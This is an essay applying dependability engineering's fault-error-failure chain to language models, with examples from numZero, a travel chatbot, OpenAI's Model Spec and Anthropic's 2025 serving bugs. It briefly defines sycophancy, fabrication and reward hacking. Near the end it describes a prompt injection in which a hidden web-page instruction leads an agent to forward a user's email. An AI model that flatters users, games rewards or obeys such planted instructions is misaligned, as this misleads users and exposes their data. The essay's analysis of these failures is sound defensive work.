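# Faults, errors and failures in language models: applying the dependability chain

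## Faults, errors and failures in dependable computing

Dependable computing is the branch of engineering that deals with computer systems people have to rely on, such as cash dispensers, aircraft and radiation therapy machines. Engineers in this field distinguish three things that are all called "bugs" in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of a problem. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is service to the user that differs from what the system was supposed to deliver. The three form a chain, but many faults sit for years without producing an error, and many errors never reach a user.

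Large language models invent citations, agree with users who are mistaken, and write code that passes its tests without solving the problem. The usual names for these behaviors (hallucination, sycophancy and reward hacking) mostly describe the output and not its cause. Researchers have begun to apply the older vocabulary of faults, errors and failures to language models, but it may not fit, because it was developed for circuits and hand-written programs.

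### Where the terms came from

Concern about errors in computing predates the electronic computer. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate and independent computers repeat the same calculation, preferably by different methods. The electronic machines of the late 1940s had unreliable parts, so their builders duplicated components and compared the results, or used three and took a vote among their outputs. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell recount this history in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*.

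The shared vocabulary dates from 1980, when two professional bodies for fault-tolerant computing formed a joint committee on terminology. Seven position papers followed in 1982, then a synthesis by Jean-Claude Laprie in 1985 and a five-language book in 1992. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, is the fullest version and covers accidental breakdowns and deliberate attacks in a single scheme. The definitions below come from that paper.

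### System, service and state

A system is anything that interacts with other things, whether it is a logic gate, a program or a network of computers with its human operators. Everything it interacts with is its environment, and the boundary separates the two. A system consists of components, each of which is itself a system. The analyst stops dividing when further detail is invisible or doesn't matter. The analyst therefore partly chooses where the boundary lies, and one analyst can treat a program as the whole system while another treats it as a component.

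A system's function is what it is intended to do. Its service is its behavior as a user perceives it, where the user may be a person or another program. The system's total state at a given moment includes its computation, communication, stored information, interconnections and physical condition. The part that users perceive at the interface where they receive the service is the external state, and the rest is the internal state. On a pocket calculator, the digits on the display are part of the external state, and a half-finished sum in memory is part of the internal state.

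A failure is an event in which delivered service departs from correct service. The period of incorrect service that follows is an outage. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, so a system can contain an error even if it never leads to a failure.

A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". The definition is modest because causes have causes of their own, and one can always ask why the programmer made the mistake or why the circuit wore out. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell describe "fault" as "a concept that serves to stop recursion". Where to stop depends on who is asking. A repair shop may only need to know that a board is broken, while a semiconductor physicist will want to know why it broke.

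### The chain, step by step

Ammann and Offutt, in *Introduction to Software Testing*, illustrate every link in the chain with numZero, a small function that counts the zeros in a list of numbers. Programmers number list items from 0, so the function's loop should start at position 0. It starts at position 1 instead, so the function skips the first item.

The wrong starting position in the code is the fault. It is dormant until some input or condition activates it, causing it to produce an error. Any call to numZero activates the fault, because the loop counter is set to 1 when it should be 0. In *Faults, Errors, Failures*, lecture slides for a testing course, Praphamontripong (2026) compares the faulty program with a correct one state by state and places the first error right after that assignment. When the call ends, the fault is dormant again. Most internal faults alternate between dormant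 and active in this way.

What happens next depends on the list. The table shows how the loop counter and the running count of zeros change for two lists that each contain one zero.

| Moment | [4, 6, 0], correct code | [4, 6, 0], faulty code | [0, 4, 6], correct code | [0, 4, 6], faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop starts | counter 0, count 0 | counter 1, count 0 | counter 0, count 0 | counter 1, count 0 |
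| Just before the second item | counter 1, count 0 | counter 1, count 0 | counter 1, count 1 | counter 1, count 0 |
| Function returns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the list [4, 6, 0], the faulty program still returns the right answer. The item it skips is not a zero, so by the second item the program is in the correct state. The fault causes an error but no failure.

With [0, 4, 6], the error propagates inside the component: the computation continues from a wrong state and turns one error into others. The wrong counter leads to a wrong count, and numZero fails when that count reaches the interface as the return value.

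Suppose a shop's stock program uses numZero to count the sold-out products in a list of stock levels, and places an order if the count is above zero. The failure of numZero is an external fault for the routine that places orders. The wrong count enters that routine's state, where it is a new error. If the routine acts on the count, no order goes out, and the shopkeeper experiences a failure of the whole program. The chain runs from fault to error to failure, the failure is then a fault for the next component, and so on. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this step to AI systems that call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. When a tool's server fails, the failure is an external fault for the program that called the tool.

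Avižienis and colleagues give two general reasons why an error can stay harmless. One is the system's structure, which may include redundancy, such as a second routine that counts the sold-out products in another way. Even unintentional redundancy can help. The other is the system's behavior, since it may never use the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite that part before using it. An error is latent if no message or signal has revealed it. The error in numZero is latent on both lists because nothing in the function checks the counter.

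A tester who tries numZero only on [4, 6, 0] will see a correct answer and may conclude that the code is fine. Praphamontripong teaches four conditions for a test to expose a fault: the test must reach the faulty code, the code must corrupt the state, the corruption must spread to the output or final state, and the tester must look at the part that is wrong. The fault in numZero is reproducible, since the same list gives the same wrong count every time, and engineers call such faults solid. Elusive faults are harder to reproduce because they become active only under some rare combination of internal state and outside requests. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive.

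### Sorting faults

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults using eight distinctions, including whether a fault arises during development or use, whether it originates inside or outside the system boundary, whether it is accidental or malicious, and whether it is permanent or temporary. Of the 256 possible combinations, they judge 31 likely and sort these into three overlapping groups.

Development faults enter while people are building or modifying the system. Examples include software flaws and logic bombs planted by malicious programmers. Physical faults affect hardware, such as a component that wears out or has a manufacturing defect. Interaction faults come from outside the system during use, and include operator input mistakes, wrong configuration settings and attacks. These groups overlap. A production defect in a chip, for example, is both a physical fault and a development fault.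 An interaction fault such as an attack usually does harm only if an internal fault, called a vulnerability, allows it to.

Some development faults are deliberate but not malicious. A developer makes a trade-off, for example to save money or preserve performance, and it turns out badly. People often recognize such a decision as a fault only after it has led to a failure.

In *The AADL Error Library*, Procter and Feiler (2018) describe a classification by effect rather than cause. It is for use with AADL, a language in which engineers model the architecture of safety-critical systems. They repeat an older complaint that cause-based schemes can put the same fault into different classes in different systems. They add that the possible causes are practically endless, while an analyst can list the observable effects in advance at a given level of detail. This objection is serious, especially where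 causes are obscure. But a developer can't work out what to repair from a list of effects. The function numZero might return 0 for [0, 4, 6] because of a bad loop or a bad memory chip, and only the bad loop requires a change to the code.

### Sorting failures

For failures the 2004 taxonomy does sort by what happens at the interface, and it does so from four viewpoints.

The domain of a failure is what is wrong with the service. The information is wrong in a content failure and arrives too early or too late in a timing failure. If both content and timing are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* applies the same division to tool calls, counting a result that never arrives as a timing failure and a malformed result as a content failure.

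Detectability describes whether a system warns the user when it fails. A failure is signaled if the system detects its own bad service and tells the user, and unsignaled if it gives no warning. The detecting mechanism can also raise a false alarm, warning of a failure when the service is correct.

When a system has more than one user, a failure is consistent if all users perceive the same incorrect service. It is inconsistent (traditionally called Byzantine) if users perceive different service, which may be correct for some of them.

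Failures range from minor, where the harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude greater. The answer of 0 from numZero is an unsignaled content failure. Its severity depends entirely on what the list describes, since an error about a hospital's blood supply could do far more harm than one about a shop's biscuits.

All real systems fail sometimes, so the taxonomy reserves the term "dependability failure" for when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and can decide badly. The first specification for a new American air traffic control system allowed complete outages of three seconds a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues use the case to show how unjustifiably high requirements can drive up the cost of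 a project or make it fail.

### What engineers do about them

There are four means of making a system dependable, and numZero can illustrate each of them.

Fault prevention keeps faults from entering a system. Ammann and Offutt point out in a comment on their code that a loop that visits every item without numbering them would have made this mistake impossible. Fault removal finds and removes the faults that get in anyway. For example, a tester runs [0, 4, 6], sees the wrong answer, traces it to the loop and changes the 1 to a 0. The tester should then run everything again, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

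Fault tolerance is meant to deliver correct service despite the faults that remain in a system. It usually works by detecting an error and then recovering. The system can return to a saved earlier state (rollback), move to a new state without the detected error (rollforward), or use redundant information to cancel the error out (compensation). The stock program could count the sold-out products with two routines and raise an alarm when they disagree. The routines should use different methods, as Lardner advised, because two copies of numZero would agree even when both were wrong. No such mechanism catches every error. A mechanism's coverage is the probability that it works, given that an error of the stated class has occurred.

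Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause trouble and how bad the trouble will be. For numZero, that would mean measuring how often real stock lists begin with a zero. This might happen often if the shop lists its best-selling product first, because that product may be the most likely to sell out.

### Other meanings of "error"

The word "error" means different things in different fields. Mathur, the author of a textbook on software testing, writes that it has no widely accepted and precise definition, and uses it for what goes wrong while a programmer is writing the program. *Other definitions*, a page of University of Washington course notes, uses the word the same way and calls the incorrect internal state a "fault", where the 2004 taxonomy calls it an error.

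Standards bodies don't agree on the meaning of "error" either. The joint software vocabulary of ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) lists three meanings: a human action that produces an incorrect result, a difference between a computed value and the correct one, and an erroneous state of the system. Electropedia's *error* (2024), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives only the difference between values. Procter and Feiler use that meaning too. So does IEC 61508-4, the vocabulary of a major safety standard, in the wording that the OPC Foundation reproduces. That wording includes a note that errors do not necessarily result in a failure or a fault.

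All three meanings of "error" apply in numZero, each to a different thing. The programmer's slip is a human error, the gap between 0 and 1 in the returned value is a discrepancy, and the counter holding 1 at the start of the loop is an erroneous state. The choice of meaning has practical consequences for language models. If an error is any gap between an answer and the truth, then a chatbot's false statement to a user is an error, and we have no word for whatever was wrong inside the system beforehand. In the 2004 sense, the false statement is a failure, and the error is the state that led to it. Asked on a safety engineers' mailing list whether the 2004 taxonomy was still useful, Ladkin (2015) answered "Yes" in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* and named the IEC vocabulary as the alternative.

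### Language models in brief

A language model is a program whose behavior comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, its weights, and only slightly from instructions a programmer wrote. Developers set the weights by training. The first stage runs through an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Later stages adjust the same weights to make the model's answers more useful. In preference training, people or other models compare or rate answers, and the procedure makes the preferred kind more likely. Another stage rewards answers that pass automated checks, such as code that passes its tests.

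Once the model is in service, its weights ordinarily stay fixed, but the context, which is the text the model works from, changes with each request. The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results that other software has added. The model uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next token. The serving software picks one, usually with some randomness (this is called sampling), adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a failure that one user reports may not appear when a developer tries to reproduce it.

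Many current products let the model act as well as answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that builds the context, calls tools, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery. The full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run is a trajectory. They restate the old terms for such systems almost unchanged: a fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure is a violation of the service specification. (The 2004 taxonomy measures failure against the function itself, which a specification may describe badly.)

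Three kinds of misbehavior get most of the attention. Fabrication, which most people call hallucination, means asserting a fact, source, result or action that the model has no basis for. Sycophancy means shifting an answer or judgment toward what the user seems to want, at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Specification gaming means satisfying a stated objective or test without achieving its intended purpose, and researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward.

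## What counts as correct service from a language model

When numZero returned 0 for [0, 4, 6], it clearly failed, because the array contains one zero. If someone asks a language model for a letter of condolence to a colleague, one reader may find the letter warm and another may find it presumptuous. A failure is a departure from correct service, so it isn't clear whether the model failed. The definition of an error depends on that of a failure, and the definition of a fault on that of an error, so none of the three terms has a definite meaning without a standard of correct service.

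### Function and specification

Avižienis and colleagues judge a program against its function, which is what people intend it to do, whereas many engineers judge it against its specification. On their account, a service can fail by departing from its specification or while complying with one that describes the function badly. In the second case, the specification itself has a fault, such as an omission, an inconsistency or an unwarranted assumption.

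Suppose a travel company has a chat assistant that answers questions about refunds. The specification requires polite answers under 100 words, drawn from the refund policy. A customer asks whether she can cancel a trip because her mother has died. The assistant politely and accurately tells her that the 14-day limit has passed, but leaves out the policy's exception for bereavement. The answer meets every written requirement, but it is a failure because it doesn't give the customer the help that the company set up the assistant to give. The fault is an omission in the specification.

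The company may find out only when she complains. Avižienis and colleagues expect that people may recognize a failure only afterwards, through its consequences. They conclude that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgment to identify. The chain can therefore be used where nobody has written a specification, but an answer is harder to check against an intention than against a document.

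### Kästner's objection

Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the usual idea of a bug doesn't carry over to machine learning. A bug is ordinarily a departure from a specification, but people use machine learning for tasks they can't specify. If someone could write down exact rules for telling cats from dogs in photographs, a programmer could turn those rules into a program without training a model. Developers also expect any model to make some wrong predictions and accept a model that is right often enough to be useful, so Kästner doesn't count a single wrong prediction as a bug.

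Some of this disagreement is about words. "Bug" usually refers to a fault, whereas a wrong prediction is at most a failure. Kästner is right that one mislabeled cat doesn't establish that the model contains anything a developer could find and repair, but this doesn't show that the label was correct service.

The missing standard is the harder part of the objection. People lack a rule for both the photographs and the condolence letter, but they agree on the answers for the photographs, so they can still recognize a wrong one. They may not agree on what the letter should say. Language models do both kinds of work, often in the same conversation, and a reply to Kästner that works for photographs may not work for letters.

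### Rushby's two kinds of requirement

The problem is older than language models. Rushby's 1988 NASA report, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, dealt largely with expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists. Rushby observed that such software generally had no specification, so its failures might go unnoticed. For example, a wrong medical or mechanical diagnosis could look reasonable until someone performed an autopsy or took the engine apart.

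Rushby proposed splitting the requirements in two. Competency requirements are the ones that concern knowledge or invite comparison with human skill, such as diagnosing a machine's faults as well as the factory's experts do. He accepted that these might have to be vague. Service requirements are all the rest, including input and output formats, processing speed and facilities for explaining an answer, and developers should state them as rigorously as for any other program. (His "service" is narrower than the taxonomy's, which covers everything the user perceives.)

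He then divided competency into desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, and minimum competency, which is how badly it may perform. His example is AALPS, a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. It was hard to define the best loading plan and harder to tell whether a given plan was the best. But the aircraft had to stay balanced while crews dropped equipment from it in flight, and a second program could check this by calculating the center of gravity at each stage.

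Language models have minimum requirements of this sort. A program can check whether a cited article exists, or whether every deadline in the travel assistant's answer appears in the refund policy. An answer that falls below the minimum is a failure, whatever anyone thinks of its style. This answers Kästner's objection for part of what language models do.

For service above the minimum, Rushby mostly relies on comparison with people, who are an awkward standard. Evaluators of MYCIN, a medical expert system, mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and asked a panel of experts to judge them all. The panel judged only 65% of MYCIN's recommendations correct, but none of the nine people scored above 62.5%. Rushby adds that if experts in a field agree with each other only 70% of the time, it makes no sense to demand that a program agree with any one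 of them 90% of the time. He also reports a study in which experts predicted students' grades less accurately than a formula that gave every piece of information equal weight. He advises agreeing on the standard before building the system and keeping to it. That prevents anyone from changing the standard later, but the agreed standard may still be a poor one.

### Burton's contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts by conceding much of Kästner's point. Except in trivial applications, he writes, nobody can specify the correct output for every input. His alternative is a contract, which limits the outputs without singling out one as correct:

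**For every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))**

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i, A is the set of assumptions about the input and the setting, and G is the set of guarantees that the output must meet whenever those assumptions hold. The guarantees don't have to describe the ideal answer. For the travel assistant, A might be that the question is in English, that it concerns a booking with the company, and that the current refund policy is in the context. G might be that every deadline and fee in the answer matches the policy and that the answer mentions any exception that applies.

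Burton, whose examples come mostly from automated driving, considers the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". To turn this into guarantees, engineers still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.

Nobody can check every possible input either, so Burton replaces "every" with a probability. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in use. The system is acceptable if

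**(sum of P(i) where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) where A holds) ≥ AC**

A language model's service counts as correct if the probability that an answer meets the guarantees, given that the request meets the assumptions, exceeds the acceptance criterion (AC). AC is the lowest probability that the people responsible will tolerate. In practice, they estimate the probability from a sample. The measured failure rate is the share of in-scope requests (those that meet the assumptions) that led to a violation, and one minus that rate has to exceed AC.

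Suppose the company tests its assistant on 10,000 in-scope requests, finds 150 violations, and has set AC at 0.99.

- Measured failure rate: 150 ÷ 10,000 = 0.015
- Share of answers that meet the guarantees: 1 − 0.015 = 0.985, or 98.5%
- Required share: more than 99%

The assistant is unacceptable, although the great majority of its answers are right. It would have passed with fewer than 100 violations. If the sample is random, the result is unlikely to be bad luck, because a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from roughly 1.3% to 1.7%. Fifteen violations in 1,000 requests would give the same measured rate, but the interval would include 1%, so the company couldn't be as sure that the assistant is unacceptable.

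The measured rate also treats every test request as equally likely, but Burton warns that nobody fully knows the real distribution of inputs in a complex setting. Suppose 9,000 of the test requests were routine, with 45 violations (0.5%), and 1,000 involved unusual bookings, with 105 violations (10.5%). If unusual bookings make up 2% of real traffic, the assistant meets its guarantees 99.3% of the time and passes. If they make up 20%, perhaps after an airline strike, the figure falls to 97.5% and the assistant fails, even though the model hasn't changed.

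The contract also lets a developer improve the score by adding assumptions, because it places no condition on the answer when an assumption is false. If A included "the question is clearly worded", the score would exclude many customers whose questions are unclear. Burton does require a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay true in operation, which is especially important for a language model because people can type anything into it.

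Correct service is still hard to specify for the condolence letter. A guarantee that the letter uses the right name and invents no memories of the dead man would rule out some bad letters, but a letter could meet both conditions and still be cold. For open-ended writing, the contract can therefore provide little more than a minimum in Rushby's sense.

### When wrong answers become unacceptable

In the taxonomy, each of the travel assistant's 150 violations is a service failure. Together they are a dependability failure, because the company had decided to tolerate fewer than 100.

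This largely answers Kästner's objection. A developer can accept that any model will give some wrong answers and still count each one as a failure, because the decision to withdraw or retrain the model depends on the total number of failures. But counting failures requires a standard for judging each answer. Someone had to decide that those 150 answers were violations, and an acceptance level doesn't help when nobody can say whether a particular answer was wrong.

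A single rate can mix trivial and serious violations, so severity needs separate treatment. Burton allows different guarantees and different limits for each safety goal, and Avižienis and colleagues note that engineers generally attach a maximum acceptable probability to each level of severity. The travel company might tolerate a wrong fee in 1% of answers but want fewer than one answer in 10,000 to send a traveler abroad without a required visa. A test of 10,000 requests is too small to establish the visa limit, because by a common rule of thumb the company would need about 30,000 requests with no such answer to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

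### What OpenAI's Model Spec settles

Some developers write specifications for general-purpose models. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made this change because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Earlier that year, OpenAI had written in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

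The clearest rules are about whose instructions prevail. OpenAI sets some hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule overrides the request. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request generally overrides the default against abuse. Objectivity is a stronger default than tone. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. A one-sided essay can therefore be correct service if the user asked for one side, but a failure if the user asked a neutral question.

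Part of a language model's specification therefore comes with the request, whereas the programmer of numZero could say what it should do before anyone supplied a list. OpenAI sets the outer limits, the developer of an application narrows the task, and the user specifies the rest, perhaps badly. A user who asks for "a short summary" but needs the dosage figures has made an omission much like the travel company's.

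OpenAI leaves other questions to judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns equally against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Two careful readers of the passage could disagree about how angry an email must be before a warning is helpful rather than annoying.

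Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. If he's right, the examples fall short of OpenAI's aim that a reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI allows for judgment calls in borderline cases, but most disputes about failure will arise in those cases.

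OpenAI doesn't treat the Spec as the final standard either. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which it usually writes to describe behavior up to three months ahead. If training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec makes sense only if it can be wrong, and it can be wrong only in comparison with the function.

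### Where to draw the boundary

The Model Spec covers only the model. OpenAI points out that the whole product also includes features such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. A user of the travel assistant deals with the whole product. Whether there was a failure can depend on whether an analyst treats the model or the product as the system.

Suppose the travel company's software fetches the refund policy, the model drafts an answer from it, a program compares the dates in the draft with the policy, and an employee reads the draft before it goes out. The real refund limit is 14 days.

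| What happened | Model alone | Application | Application with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes "30 days"; the date check catches it and the model tries again successfully | Failure | Correct service | Correct service |
| The model writes "30 days"; the date check misses it and the employee corrects it | Failure | Failure | Correct service |
| The software fetches last year's policy, which allowed 30 days; the model repeats it and the employee approves it | Correct service | Failure | Failure |

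The last row assumes that the model's function is to answer from the policy it receives. If so, the model performed that function, and the outdated policy was an external fault. Someone who thinks the model's function is to tell customers the truth would call its answer a failure as well, though nothing in the context could have shown that the policy was old.

In the first two rows, a failure of the model is only an error in the larger system, because something removed the wrong date before it reached the customer. If the 150 violations came from the application and the reviewer catches 80% of them without adding mistakes, 30 reach customers. The service is then right 99.7% of the time, and a product that failed its acceptance test now passes. The reviewer's coverage, here 80%, may fall on a busy day. Review also takes time, and if it delays a correct answer about the 14-day limit until day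 15, the customer experiences a timing failure that the model alone would not have caused.

The right boundary depends on the purpose. A customer cares about what the company sends, while an engineer choosing between two models needs to look at the drafts. But a model's developer has an interest in the narrowest boundary, and the company selling the reviewed service has an interest in the widest, so a failure rate means little unless its author states the boundary.

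### Who judges

Brian Randell, who co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, had already analyzed the concept of failure in *On Failures and Faults* (2003). In slides for a 2008 talk, *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, he argues that systems "come in threes": the system itself, its environment, and a "judgemental system" that determines whether a failure has occurred. The judgemental system may be a circuit that detects failures as they happen, a person with a specification, or a court of enquiry that reviews events afterwards.

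The travel assistant could face all of these. The date check judges a draft within milliseconds, but only on its dates. The customer judges the answer when she reads it, and she is also part of the assistant's environment. Randell allows for such overlap in a mailing-list message quoted in Morgan's *Program Specification* (2020). A court might judge the same answer a year later, with access to the policy and the booking records.

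Randell accepts that judges may disagree with each other, and that the same judge may reach different judgements at different times. A customer who reads that she will get a refund is satisfied with the answer until the company refuses to pay. A higher judge may also decide that a judge has failed. Users sometimes prefer answers that flatter them, and automated graders can have faults. A judge who examines the system afterwards may have incomplete evidence of what happened inside it. An investigator with only the customer's chat log couldn't tell whether the model was given an outdated policy or misread the current one.

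Some of the judge's decisions can be checked against facts. For example, anyone with the current policy can establish that the limit was 14 days. But judges may disagree about which exceptions apply, and so about whether an answer meets the guarantee to mention them. If a second judge read the same 10,000 answers and excused 60 of the 150 violations because the omitted exceptions didn't seem to apply, the assistant would score 99.1% and pass.

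## Faults in training, serving and use

After a judge calls an answer a failure, someone still has to find the cause. The same bad answer could come from the model's training, the software that runs the model, the hardware, or what the user typed. The chain is easiest to apply when engineers have traced a problem from its cause to its repair. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of such an investigation in September 2025.

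### A serving bug from fault to repair

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic, traces the complaints to three bugs in the company's serving systems. One bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in the step that chooses each token.

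To choose each token, Claude's serving software keeps the most probable candidates, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random. Sorting the tokens is awkward because each model runs across dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable ones. Its errors should have affected only very improbable tokens.

The fault was a bug in the compiler that translates this code into instructions for TPUs, Google's AI chips. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the approximate method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

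Engineers had seen the most probable token disappear in December 2024 and had installed a workaround. They later attributed the problem to a mismatch in precision: the model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some calculations to 32 bits, so the two versions could rank different tokens first. On August 26, 2025, the engineers deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. Avižienis and colleagues advise combining this kind of masking with error detection, because silent masking can conceal that a system is losing its protection. If the workaround had reported each error it caught, the engineers might have kept it.

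From then on, a request in the wrong kind of batch activated the fault. The error was a list of candidate tokens that lacked the best one. The software picked from the remaining tokens, and its choice became part of the context for the rest of the answer. These errors didn't always spoil the answer. According to the postmortem, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". When it didn't recover, the user received a poor answer without any warning, which is an unsignaled content failure.

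Anthropic restored service by rolling back the August change, for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug there. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17. The rollback ended the failures but left the fault in the compiler. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. Engineers generally correct a development fault only after restoring service.

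The chain fits this case well because the faulty operation has an exact specification. A program can check whether a list contains the most probable tokens without judging Claude's answer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test might have caught the bug or missed it, because whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

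Anthropic had a similar episode in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits were making the program look frozen. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on April 7.
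- On March 26, engineers shipped code to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the code delete it on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16, they added a line to the agent's standing instructions that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. The line had passed weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each one, and a broader set of evaluations included one with a 3% drop.

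The deletion bug was an ordinary coding mistake. The lower default was a deliberate trade-off, and people recognize that kind of fault only from its consequences. The word limit was also deliberate. It was a fault only in combination with a particular model and particular other instructions, so nobody could have found the problem by checking that instruction alone.

### Sorting the candidate causes

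None of these six faults was in the model's weights. The table adds the weights and the other main candidates, and sorts them into the three groups from the 2004 taxonomy.

| Candidate cause | Kind of fault | What activates it | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or maliciously planted training data | Development | A training run that uses the data | The model's developer, by changing the data and retraining |
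| A training objective that rewards the wrong behavior | Development | A training run | The model's developer, by changing the objective and retraining |
| Learned weights | Development | A request that the model handles badly | The model's developer, by further training |
| Prompts and harness code | Development | A request, or a condition such as a long pause | The application's developer |
| Serving software | Development, or interaction if an operator chose a wrong setting | Batch size, routing or load | The company that runs the servers, or its supplier |
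| Hardware | Physical | A calculation that uses the defective part, or conditions such as heat | The data center's operator, by replacing the part |
| Faulty or hostile input | Interaction | Nothing further, since an external fault is active when it arrives | The sender, if it was a mistake; otherwise a developer must remove the weakness it exploits |

A training pipeline is a system whose service is to deliver a model's weights. The training data and the objective are parts of that system, not of the finished model. If the data are bad, the pipeline has a fault, and when it delivers bad weights, it fails. For the model, those weights are a development fault that stays dormant until a request activates it. Avižienis and colleagues allow the chain to pass from one system to another in this way when the first creates the second. A physical fault in the training computers, such as a defective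 chip, could also leave a wrong number in the weights.

Training objectives matter most for the three kinds of misbehavior introduced earlier. Possible faults include scoring that rewards guessing, preference ratings that favor agreement, and rewards a model can earn without doing the task.

Changes to a running service are harder to classify, because Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance as part of development but treat a wrong parameter setting as an interaction fault. The misconfiguration that put Thai characters into English answers would then be an interaction fault, while the compiler bug in the same serving system was a development fault. The distinction matters little to an engineer who only has to undo a change.

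When the fault is hostile input, the person responsible for it may not be the one who can remove it. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's email, and follows it. The page is the external fault, and the vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in documents. Nobody can remove every hostile page, but the model's developer can train against that tendency, and the application's developer can cut off the agent's access to email while it is browsing.

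### When the model works as built

Suppose the travel assistant counts days correctly, except that it is often off by one when a trip crosses the International Date Line. Some customers get the wrong deadline even though the servers are running properly, the prompt is clear, and the training program did what its programmers wrote.

The car industry has a standard for this kind of problem, ISO 21448. Burton explains that older safety standards cover malfunctions, meaning random hardware faults and systematic mistakes in hardware or software. ISO 21448 covers risks from functional insufficiencies, which are limitations of a system that works as built, and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A triggering condition is an input that exposes an insufficiency. Here the insufficiency is the model's poor handling of the date line, and a question about a flight from Auckland to Honolulu could be a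 triggering condition.

In Burton's version of the chain, a limitation in the training data or the model's architecture causes an insufficiency. A triggering condition exposes it, and the model produces an erroneous output. Another part of the system may catch that output. In a car, for example, a program could check a camera's result against radar, or reject a pedestrian detection that seems to move impossibly fast. Burton calls it a safety-related failure when this step doesn't compensate enough for the error and the output can lead to an unsafe action.

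In the 2004 taxonomy, the model's erroneous output is a failure of the model and an error in the larger system, so Burton's version differs mainly in where it draws the system boundary. It also omits any wrong state inside the model, going straight from the insufficiency to the output.

A functional insufficiency is still a fault in the 2004 sense, since it causes errors. The separate name is useful because the remedies differ. Anthropic could end its failures by reverting to earlier code, but a developer whose model has never understood the date line has no better version to revert to.

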